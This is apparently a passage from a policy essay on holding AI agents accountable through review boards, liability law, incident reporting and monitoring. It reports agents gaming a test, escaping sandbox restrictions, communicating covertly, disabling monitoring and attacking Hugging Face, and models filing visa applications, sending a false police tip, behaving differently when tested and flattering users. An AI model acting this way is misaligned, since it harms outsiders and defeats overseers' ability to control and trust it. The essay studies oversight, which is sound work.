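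It also supports Douek's complaint that cases arrive in a haphazard order. The Board began hearing cases about individual posts in 2020, but its first review of how Meta disables accounts came in late 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The following June, the Board said that one account ban raised "serious questions" about due process in Meta's procedure, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, so a reviewer who had started by examining the whole system would probably have looked at account bans sooner.

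The Board also depends on Meta for funding, though an irrevocable trust holds the money. A scholarly chapter, *Actually Existing Platform Self-Constraint Up to a Point*, lists protecting Meta from criticism "by creating the appearance of oversight" as one of the Board's functions, but leaves open whether the oversight is real.

Other bodies decide far more cases. The DSA lets users take disputes to independent settlement bodies, and one of these received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When it could review the content, it overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time. Many users therefore had a good case, and the platforms' own procedures hadn't put things right. The 74% rate doesn't mean platforms are usually wrong, since people mostly dispute decisions that look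 wrong to them.

These decisions aren't binding, and Appeals Centre Europe says it is unclear how far platforms carry them out. It asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content that were no longer public and received two. It hopes its decisions can form a "heatmap" of systemic risks. That is more realistic with 43,000 disputes a year than with 65 decisions, but the map will still reflect where people complain and where platforms cooperate, as well as where the risks are.

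### Boards that audit patterns

American police oversight has used both models for decades. Civilian review boards examine individual complaints against officers, while police auditors examine a department's policies, its handling of complaints in general, and any patterns in its conduct, such as repeated use of force by one unit.

Complaints against police seldom succeed, with or without a civilian review board. Large US police agencies received about 26,000 complaints about the use of force in 2002 and upheld about 8% of them, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Departments with a board received more complaints per officer and upheld a smaller share. This doesn't prove that boards fail, because a board may encourage people to bring complaints that are harder to prove, and cities with worse relations between police and public may be more likely to create one.

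The criminologist Samuel Walker argues that police auditors achieve more than review boards because they can get a department to change its policies, but his evidence comes largely from case studies of a few cities. A 2016 research review by De Angelis, Rosenthal and Buchner found too little evidence to say which model works better. Auditors usually can't order changes either, so their influence depends largely on whether the police chief and the city's politicians listen to them.

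Safety boards have a stronger record. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, has long reported that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. The Oversight Board's 74% figure isn't comparable because it includes work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. Airlines also have more to gain from preventing crashes than a retailer has from paying refunds.

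### What the refused customer is owed

The main objection to reviewing systems is that a person whom an agent wrongly refuses is owed an answer, however well the agent performs on average. Douek's argument concerns how to hold a platform accountable, not what the platform owes each user, so the retailer still owes the refused customer $80.

Griffin and Stallman doubt that having a badly paid moderator glance at a post serves anyone's dignity. They are probably right, but a customer can reasonably reply that she wants a proper review. They themselves accept that some people should get one, since they make an exception for lost accounts.

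Much of the case against individual review depends on workload, which varies a lot between systems. A large platform might need more reviewers than it could hire to reconsider every contested post. The retailer gets only 30 complaints a month, which one employee could investigate properly in about a week. Even if all 300 customers who noticed the error complained, the retailer could still check their receipts.

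Individual corrections also keep their value for longer when money is at stake. Douek questions whether an appeal is useful six months after a Facebook post, when the world has moved on. A refund is worth almost as much after six months as on the first day. A rejected job applicant is closer to the Facebook user's position, because the employer will have hired somebody else by then.

Aggregated claims would answer the objection better than ordinary audits, provided the reviewer could order payment as well as reform. The retailer would then have to repay everyone affected by the same fault, including people who never complained. But reviewing a category of cases won't catch errors that fit no pattern. If the agent misreads one customer's smudged receipt, she'll still need someone to look at her case.

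### How far the comparison with moderation goes

AI agents share the features of moderation software that matter most to Douek's argument. They make many decisions, and a choice by the deployer or provider can produce the same error thousands of times. Appeals about agents will probably be skewed in the same way, since customers rarely complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

Refund disputes, unlike disputes about harmful speech, usually have a right answer that can be found by checking the receipt, the date and the returns policy. Correcting individual errors is therefore less futile than it can be in content moderation, and auditors reviewing the whole system also have a firmer standard to apply.

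An AI agent's actions can be harder to reverse than moderation decisions. A platform can restore a deleted post, though perhaps too late for anyone to read it. If an agent cancels a seat on a full flight, neither an appeal nor an audit will recover it. Audits can still help by showing which actions need a person's approval beforehand.

The Oversight Board is trying to extend its work to AI. In July 2026 it published tests of ten AI models, but no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The tests looked for limits on users' free expression, so they show little about how an agent behaves when it can spend money or change records.

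Auditors also have to consider that agents may behave better when a situation looks like a test. This resembles the problem Bernstein found in factories, and it is a reason to sample logs of ordinary work instead of relying on staged exercises.

Random samples can also miss the worst failures when those failures are rare. In Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5 within the company, fewer than 0.01% of outputs were attempts to get round restrictions. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would have more than an 80% chance of containing none. An auditor could read the whole sample and correctly report a low error rate without seeing the kind of log that a security team would most want to see.

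## The case for relying on liability, and its effect on candid reporting

An outside auditor who reads 2,000 outputs can easily miss a rare failure, and usually loses nothing by missing it. A company that has to pay for the harm its agent causes has a stronger reason to keep looking for failures. It also holds the logs, knows which tools the agent can use and can change the agent the same day. Some economists and lawyers therefore argue that claims for damages can achieve much of what oversight is meant to achieve. On this view, a judge doesn't need to know how to supervise an agent, because companies that expect to pay for harm will pay for monitoring whenever it costs less than the harm it would prevent.

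Liability may also discourage the incident reports that other kinds of oversight depend on. California's case against OpenAI is an early test of this for AI agents, because several of its most damaging allegations are based on information from OpenAI itself.

### When liability can replace inspection

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that the choice between them depends on four things:

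- whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
- whether a company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- how likely it is to escape a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

Differences in knowledge and running costs usually favour liability over regulation. The retailer knows far more than a regulator about which refunds its agent refuses. Courts spend time only when somebody claims a loss, whereas inspectors also visit companies that have done nothing wrong. Regulation does better when companies can't pay or are unlikely to face a claim, for example because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly across many people. In the standard economic argument for liability, Shavell concluded that combining it with regulation is often best.

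### The share of the harm that a company pays for

Suppose an agent causes a loss of H dollars, and the company has to pay for it with probability q. If courts award only what the victim lost, the company's expected liability is qH. When q is below 1, this is less than the loss, so the company has too little reason to prevent it. To restore the full incentive, the award would have to be H/q, which makes the expected liability equal to H.

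The retailer's agent wrongly refuses $80,000 in refunds a month, and the retailer pays 30 claims worth $2,400 in total, so q is 3%. For the awards to add up to $80,000, each would have to be $80/0.03, or about $2,667, which is 33 times the refund.

Even this isn't quite enough, because the retailer also keeps the money it refuses to pay. If checking refusals properly cost $10,000 a month, the retailer would break even without the check, keeping $80,000 and paying $80,000 in awards, and would be $10,000 worse off with it. The awards would have to total more than $90,000, or 37.5 times the present $2,400, before the check paid for itself. The formula works better when the company gains nothing from the harm, as when a travel agent's software cancels the wrong person's trip.

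Larger awards would also attract more claims. If all 300 customers who notice the error claimed, q would rise to 30%, and an award of $300 would cover the refunds and the cost of the check. American law sometimes sets a fixed sum that makes small claims worth bringing. The federal law on unwanted telephone calls, for example, lets people claim $500 for an unlawful call even if it cost them nothing. At $500 each, 30 claims would cost the retailer $15,000, which it could ignore, but 300 would cost $150,000.

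Multiplied awards can deter a company without compensating most of its victims. With awards of $2,667, the retailer would pay for all the harm, but the money would go to 30 customers and the other 970 would get nothing. An order to search the logs and repay all 1,000 would compensate every victim without multiplying any award, and the expense of the search would give the retailer a reason to avoid the errors. A class action, in which one case covers everyone with the same claim, could produce such an order. But many American companies' terms require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, which usually rules out a class action.

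### Companies that can't pay and losses that nobody can prove

Raising damage awards doesn't help if the company can't pay them. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets deploys an agent that has a 1% chance each year of destroying $100 million worth of other companies' data. The expected harm is $1 million a year. But the start-up can lose only its $2 million, so its expected liability is $20,000 a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

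Compulsory insurance could fill some of this gap. An insurer that had to cover the whole loss would charge about $1 million a year plus its own costs, and could offer a discount to companies that monitor their agents well. But it would need to know which kinds of monitoring work, and insurers have little history of agent failures to learn from. This is one reason liability may depend on good incident reports.

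Proving causation is a separate obstacle. Suppose the hiring agent's date error removes 20 equally qualified applicants, one of whom would otherwise have got the job. Each had a 5% chance of getting it, so none can show that she probably lost it because of the error. Under the usual standard of proof, the employer would owe them nothing for the lost salary.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares the difficulty of proving causation in AI cases to that in medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have helped the patient. Some courts have responded by compensating patients for the lost chance of recovery. If a court did the same here and valued the job at $50,000, each applicant would get $2,500 and the employer would pay for the full loss.

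Herbosch uses this comparison to argue that AI agents don't need a new liability system, because most of them resemble other products. The law needs only targeted changes for hard cases, such as agents that are especially complex or opaque, and agents whose benefits go largely to people other than the company that pays for the harm. Full liability could lead a company to withdraw an agent of this last kind even if it does more good than harm. Herbosch also sees a strong case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. That would help claimants in the United States, where someone harmed by a manufacturing defect generally doesn't have to prove that the company was careless.

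In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is less confident that existing methods will work. People usually control those who act for them through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt argues that these may be ineffective for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use and when it should ask for permission, and the user may not be able to check what the agent does.

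A company can't buy monitoring that doesn't exist, which is a problem for the claim that liability produces monitoring. But liability could still make the company use the agent for fewer tasks, limit what the agent can spend or wait for a better model. A rule that required only "reasonable" monitoring might not have that effect, because the company could meet the standard and keep using the agent as before. Kolt includes liability among the principles for governing agents but pairs it with visibility into what they do.

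### What harmed people can claim today

Ordinary law has already handled some simple cases. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$812 after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that refuses a refund.

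California has a similar law. Since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A customer would still have to show that the refusal was wrong, and a more complicated claim could fail for lack of evidence about the cause.

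Claimants in the United States mostly rely on older types of claim. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from a case about a chatbot, alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. Lawyers could make the same claims against the provider of an agent.

The EU has updated its rules on defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also makes the proof easier:

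- If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an agent's logs.
- If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

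These rules would help a family whose photographs an AI assistant deleted, because the directive covers the loss of personal data as well as death, injury and damage to property. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it wouldn't help the customer who is short $80, the applicant whom the hiring agent rejected or the passenger who lost her seat.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law that might have helped some of them, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rejected applicant now depends on national laws, which vary in how much they help claimants with evidence. The AI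 Act's legislators had assumed that such laws already provide effective remedies.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first large lawsuits over agents that escaped human control concern agents being tested, not agents in commercial use. On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

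According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission, or causing its agents to do so. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST could have difficulty proving that OpenAI acted knowingly, since OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack until Hugging Face told it. LASST responds that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

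LASST, which wasn't the victim of the break-in, wants a court order to prevent another one, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. In November, four other nonprofits, whose counsel include one of LASST's lawyers, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents from news reports. In one, an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. In another, an agent bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. This suit also asks for a court order, so it resembles outside oversight more than a claim for compensation.

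California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

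Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). How much that would deter OpenAI depends on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, or $44 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the Hugging Face attack. None of these penalties would pay for repairs at Hugging Face.

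### Which allegations came from OpenAI

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Several other allegations rely on information that OpenAI disclosed or that outsiders could hardly have obtained except from the company.

| Allegation | Where the information came from | Could the state have learned it without OpenAI? |
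|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI later announced it | Yes |
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack | The figures match METR's investigation | Probably not |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later | OpenAI's own account | In part, since Hugging Face knows when it told OpenAI |
| OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office | Probably not |
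| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's report in October | Probably not |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable | OpenAI's research report in November | Yes, from other research, but not as OpenAI's own finding |
| OpenAI didn't carry out the monitoring in its Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's published policy, which the state compares with its conduct | Only the policy itself |
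| OpenAI didn't properly answer the state's subpoena | The attorney general's own dealings with OpenAI | Yes |

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the matching figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an investigation with which OpenAI cooperated voluntarily. Vinyas (2026) notes in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, that the suit rests partly on the state attorney general's own investigation.

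Other evidence reached state officials through leaks. In August, state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about warning signs before the attack. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes accounts of an agent that left notes explaining how other agents could escape OpenAI's restrictions, and cites four people familiar with the company's training practices. A company that publishes nothing still can't be sure of keeping its failures out of court, because its staff and victims may talk.

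The case still gives other developers reasons to say less. A company can avoid admitting to 80 losses of control by never counting them, and avoid misleading anyone about its safeguards by never describing them. METR's investigation raises a similar concern, because developers may be less willing to let independent evaluators read their logs if a state can quote the results in a complaint.

But in the complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and received what the complaint calls "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". A developer that wanted to avoid such a suit would have a reason to cooperate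 with investigators, even if it also had a reason to publish less.

OpenAI's behaviour doesn't settle which reason is stronger. After LASST sued and Bonta sent the subpoena, OpenAI reported in October that agents could disable monitoring, and in November it published research on how hard capable models are to supervise. It describes its response to the incident as "extensive and transparent", but the state says the company has refused to provide detailed records. If that is true, OpenAI kept publishing general findings while withholding the details most useful to claimants. It might have withheld them even without a lawsuit, since the same records could expose security weaknesses or trade secrets.

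### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have faced this problem for decades, and several governments protect reports of medical mistakes from use in lawsuits or disciplinary cases. The research partly supports the idea that fear of lawsuits suppresses reporting, but it doesn't show that legal protection alone fixes the problem.

The clearest support comes from *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman et al., 2005), a survey of hospital leaders in six American states. Of the respondents, 69% thought a mandatory reporting system without confidentiality would discourage reports within their own hospitals, and 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits. These were predictions, and the respondents had an interest in confidentiality because their hospitals might be sued.

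Staff often give other reasons for not reporting. In *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006), Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia. The most common deterrent was a lack of feedback, which 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses mentioned. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't considered the event reportable.

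Legal protection wouldn't solve that problem. Even with complete immunity, the retailer's staff could still fail to report 1,000 wrong refusals, because nobody had told them that a wrong refusal counts as an incident.

Denmark's experience is more encouraging. A law that took effect in 2004 required hospital staff to report harmful events and protected them from punishment based on their reports. Reporting then grew for years, but because the duty and the protection began together, the increase doesn't show how much the protection contributed. It also doesn't show whether staff became more open about their worst mistakes or simply reported more minor ones.

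The United States chose voluntary reporting with strong confidentiality. Under a 2005 law, hospitals can send information about mistakes to approved patient safety organisations, and claimants generally can't obtain it. In 2019, the same inspector general reported that only 59% of general hospitals in Medicare worked with such an organisation.

None of these studies compares similar hospitals with and without legal protection, which would be the best test. Together, they suggest that protection helps when people already recognise a problem and fear the consequences of reporting it. AI companies that log their agents' failures but hesitate to share them may be in this position. For a company that doesn't look for failures, a duty to monitor would probably matter more.

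### The White House's offer to companies that report

The US government has tried threats as well as protection. In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force changed its approach a month later and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily disclose critical security incidents. Officials were concerned that existing standards for regulatory action could discourage companies from sharing information. The evidence for this shift is weak because Emergent is a software company and its account relies on an unnamed administration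 official who described a closed meeting.

If the account is accurate, the offer would address only part of what companies fear. Regulatory liability covers penalties and other action by agencies, not private lawsuits such as the LASST suit or a claim by Hugging Face. Federal agencies also can't stop California from enforcing its own laws. A developer deciding whether to disclose an attack like the one on Hugging Face would gain some protection from federal regulators but still face suits like those OpenAI now faces.

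The time limit is also a problem because a company may need months to work out what its agents did, and would want to know whether a report made in the eleventh month would still protect it two years later. Emergent reports that the limits could last beyond the first 12 months. The task force only advised agencies, so companies would need to see what each agency promised before relying on that protection.

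This kind of offer leaves victims' claims against the company intact, so they can still seek compensation. But fear of those claims may be what keeps the company quiet, so the offer may not make it more candid.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Lawmakers could protect a company's report while leaving the underlying facts available to claimants. American aviation law similarly keeps crash investigators' conclusions out of damages cases but allows their factual findings. The 2005 law on patient safety also leaves original medical records outside its protection. A patient can therefore get the chart that records a wrong dose, even though she can't demand the hospital's confidential analysis of why the nurse gave it.

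A similar rule could protect the retailer's analysis of the wrong refusals while letting customers keep access to the agent's logs. The retailer's engineers could then write honestly about the cause without giving claimants an admission to use against the company.

Companies may try to extend the protection to records it wasn't meant to cover. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of harmful medical incidents, but a hospital argued that it could withhold some reports because it had put them into the protected federal system. In 2017, the state's Supreme Court ruled that putting records into that system didn't make them secret if state law required the hospital to keep them. A rule for AI agents would need the same limit, or a company could hide its ordinary logs by attaching them to an incident report.

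The line between a fact and a report is harder to draw for agents, because outsiders may learn of a failure only from the company's report. Each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported left traces in the logs, which would count as facts, but someone had to find those events and decide that they were losses of control. If the law protected the resulting list, a claimant might have the right to see the logs but not know where to look.

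The rule would therefore have to make some parts of a report available: that an incident happened, when it happened, which system was involved and whom it affected. The company's analysis of the incident's causes and discussion of possible fixes could stay protected. Under this rule, California could still have used the number of incidents against OpenAI, so the company would still have had some reason not to disclose it. A duty to report could limit that temptation if a regulator checked some logs to see whether companies had left incidents out.

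Access to the facts would also help some claimants much more than others. Hugging Face has engineers who can read an agent's logs and enough at stake to pay a lawyer. The customer who is short $80 can't hire an expert to find out why the agent refused her, so she could use the logs only through a class action or a public body.

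## Which agent failures each channel can detect and correct

Someone has to suspect a failure before anyone can use an agent's logs to sue a company or fix the agent. A customer may notice a missing refund, but no single applicant can tell that a hiring agent rejects slightly more women than men. The choice among monitoring, incident reports, complaints, review boards and courts therefore depends partly on which failures each can find.

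The table compares these channels for eight kinds of failure. The first word in each cell shows how likely people using the channel are to detect the failure. The rest shows what they can then correct, where "agent" means a change to the agent and "loss" means a remedy for the person harmed. The entries are judgements based on the assumption that staff are competent and have access to the logs, and that companies act on the reports and findings they receive.

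| Failure | Monitoring | Incident reports | Complaints and ombudsmen | Review boards | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | Likely: agent | Unlikely: agent | Likely: both | Likely: agent | Unlikely: both |
| Gaming a target | Possible: agent | Possible: agent | Possible: loss | Likely: agent | Possible: both |
| Flattery or manipulation that leaves the user content | Possible: agent | Unlikely: agent | Unlikely: loss | Possible: agent | Unlikely: both |
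| Harm to outsiders | Possible: agent | Possible: agent | Possible: loss | Possible: agent | Possible: both |
| Exceeding permissions | Likely: agent | Possible: agent | Unlikely: loss | Unlikely: agent | Unlikely: both |
| Acting differently when tested | Possible: agent, in part | Unlikely: agent, in part | Possible: loss | Possible: agent, in part | Unlikely: loss |
| Bias visible only in totals | Likely: agent | Unlikely: agent | Unlikely: loss | Likely: agent | Possible: both |
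| Faults arising between agents | Possible: one agent | Possible: agents | Possible: loss | Possible: agents | Unlikely: loss |

Channels differ less in what they can correct than in what they can detect. Monitoring, incident reports and review boards mostly lead to changes in the agent, while complaints mostly lead to payments. Courts can order both, but few failures reach court.

### What a random check can find

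If a share p of an agent's decisions is wrong, a random sample of n decisions checked by reviewers has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one error. The refund agent wrongly refuses one request in 200, so p is 0.5%, and a random sample of 600 decisions has a 95% chance of including a wrongful refusal.

The reviewers may still overlook a wrongful refusal. If they do not know about the extended returns period, the agent's log will look correct to them too. If they recognise only half of the wrongful refusals, p is effectively 0.25%, and their chance of finding at least one falls to 78%.

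Reviewers can find errors more easily if they know which kind of decision to check. Suppose the agent refuses 20,000 requests a month, 1,000 of them wrongly. One refusal in 20 is then wrong, so reviewers need to read only 59 random refusals for a 95% chance of including a wrongful one. But if they read only refusals, they would never see a refund that the agent paid by mistake.

Random checks are nearly useless for finding very rare failures. If a failure affects one decision in a million, an agent handling 200,000 requests a month would make it about once every five months. Reviewers who checked 600 of those decisions a month at random would come across one about every 139 years. The person harmed may notice at once, though. If the agent charges a customer $8,000 instead of refunding her $80, she'll probably complain when she sees her bank statement.

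Failures that are both rare and invisible to the victim are the hardest to detect. Finding them usually requires software to search every log, which works only if somebody has decided what to search for. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. Even if ten transcripts recorded each of the four cases, a random sample of 600 would have had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of including any of them.

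### Why most victims stay silent

In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1980–81), the law and society scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat described three steps that lead to a complaint. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has harmed her. In "blaming", she holds somebody else responsible. In "claiming", she tells that person or company and asks for a remedy. People can drop out at any step, and the scholars argued that most do so early, before an outsider could observe a dispute.

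Of the refund agent's 1,000 victims each month, 970 never make a claim. Of these, 700 don't realise that the agent was wrong. Some don't check for the money and so stop at naming, while others think they misread the returns policy and stop at blaming. The other 270 know the agent was wrong but still don't claim.

An easier complaints form could help only those 270. If the retailer sent every refused customer the rule the agent had applied, some of the people who blame themselves might realise they are wrong to do so. Somebody has to search the logs for customers who never check.

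Agents make naming and blaming harder, especially for outsiders. If an AI travel agent cancels a passenger's seat, she will notice the loss at the airport but probably blame the airline. Organisations with technical staff can also fail to notice harm. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reported that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests and that two of the companies hadn't noticed.

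### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, but it couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, and it intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

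The following timeline draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's longer technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled later alerts did not grasp the significance |
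| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to a security test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems | A failed internal service that agents had taken over | Staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion by an unknown AI system | It cut off the intruder, and told the public on 16 July |
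| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day |

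OpenAI therefore learned of the attack from its victim, and for three days it didn't know that its own agents were the likely attackers. It had detected signs of trouble three times before the attack, but nobody connected them and stopped the tests for good. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

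Hugging Face could expel the intruder but couldn't stop the agents. OpenAI could, but it didn't know what they had done. The companies linked the intrusion to the agents by comparing evidence. OpenAI says it had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate is plausible but benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident.

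The agents in this incident were being tested with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce its models' tendency to break into systems during the same kind of test by more than a hundredfold. The incident is better evidence about who notices a failure than about how often commercial agents will attack anyone.

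### The visa applications and the false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents that the recipients apparently hadn't recognised. Its models, again under test, had submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when Anthropic's reviewers found them. The agents had also tried to access a range of other government websites, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026).

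A Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to have seen someone matching the description near the scene. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable. By luck, the police system had marked the tip as spam, and no investigator saw it.

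The police could hardly have complained earlier, because the tip looked like it came from a member of the public. If detectives had acted on it, the person they questioned would have been even less likely to suspect an AI company. Anthropic found the tip by reviewing its own records, so monitoring did detect the failure, but 72 days late. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) reports that the White House responded by demanding incident reports and corrective action.

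### Mistakes, gamed targets and contented users

Misread instructions are the easiest failure to detect, because the right answer is in the retailer's own policy. A reviewer or ombudsman can compare the receipt with the policy and see that the agent ignored the extended returns period. The ombudsman can then recommend a refund and a correction to the agent. Such errors rarely lead to an incident report or a lawsuit, because a refused $80 refund meets no legal definition of a serious incident and few people will sue over it.

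An agent that games a target is harder to catch through monitoring, because the number its managers watch improves. If the retailer tracks refund spending, wrongful refusals look like savings. Complaints reveal the refusals but not the reason for them, so an ombudsman may get customers their money back without discovering that refusals improve the agent's score. A review board can compare that score with an independent check of the agent's decisions and ask what the retailer rewards. A court can obtain the same evidence if a claimant knows enough to ask for it.

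The Hugging Face attack began as an attempt to game a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

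Monitoring only the scores would have missed all of this. The remedy also had to go beyond the one test, because OpenAI found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for similar shortcuts. It says it is expanding automated graders that judge how a model completed a task and reward models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's report left out the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what triggered their behavior.

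Flattery and manipulation can stop users from wanting to complain. Suppose the refund agent learns to warmly and politely persuade refused customers that they misread the returns policy. If it convinces half of the 300 who would otherwise have noticed the error, complaints fall from 30 to 15 a month while wrongful refusals stay at 1,000. A supervisor who relied on complaints would think the agent had improved.

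Research on chatbots suggests that user satisfaction scores are a poor safeguard. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which flattering models validated users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted those models. In another study, people gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude that had left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. Training a model on user feedback could make the problem worse.

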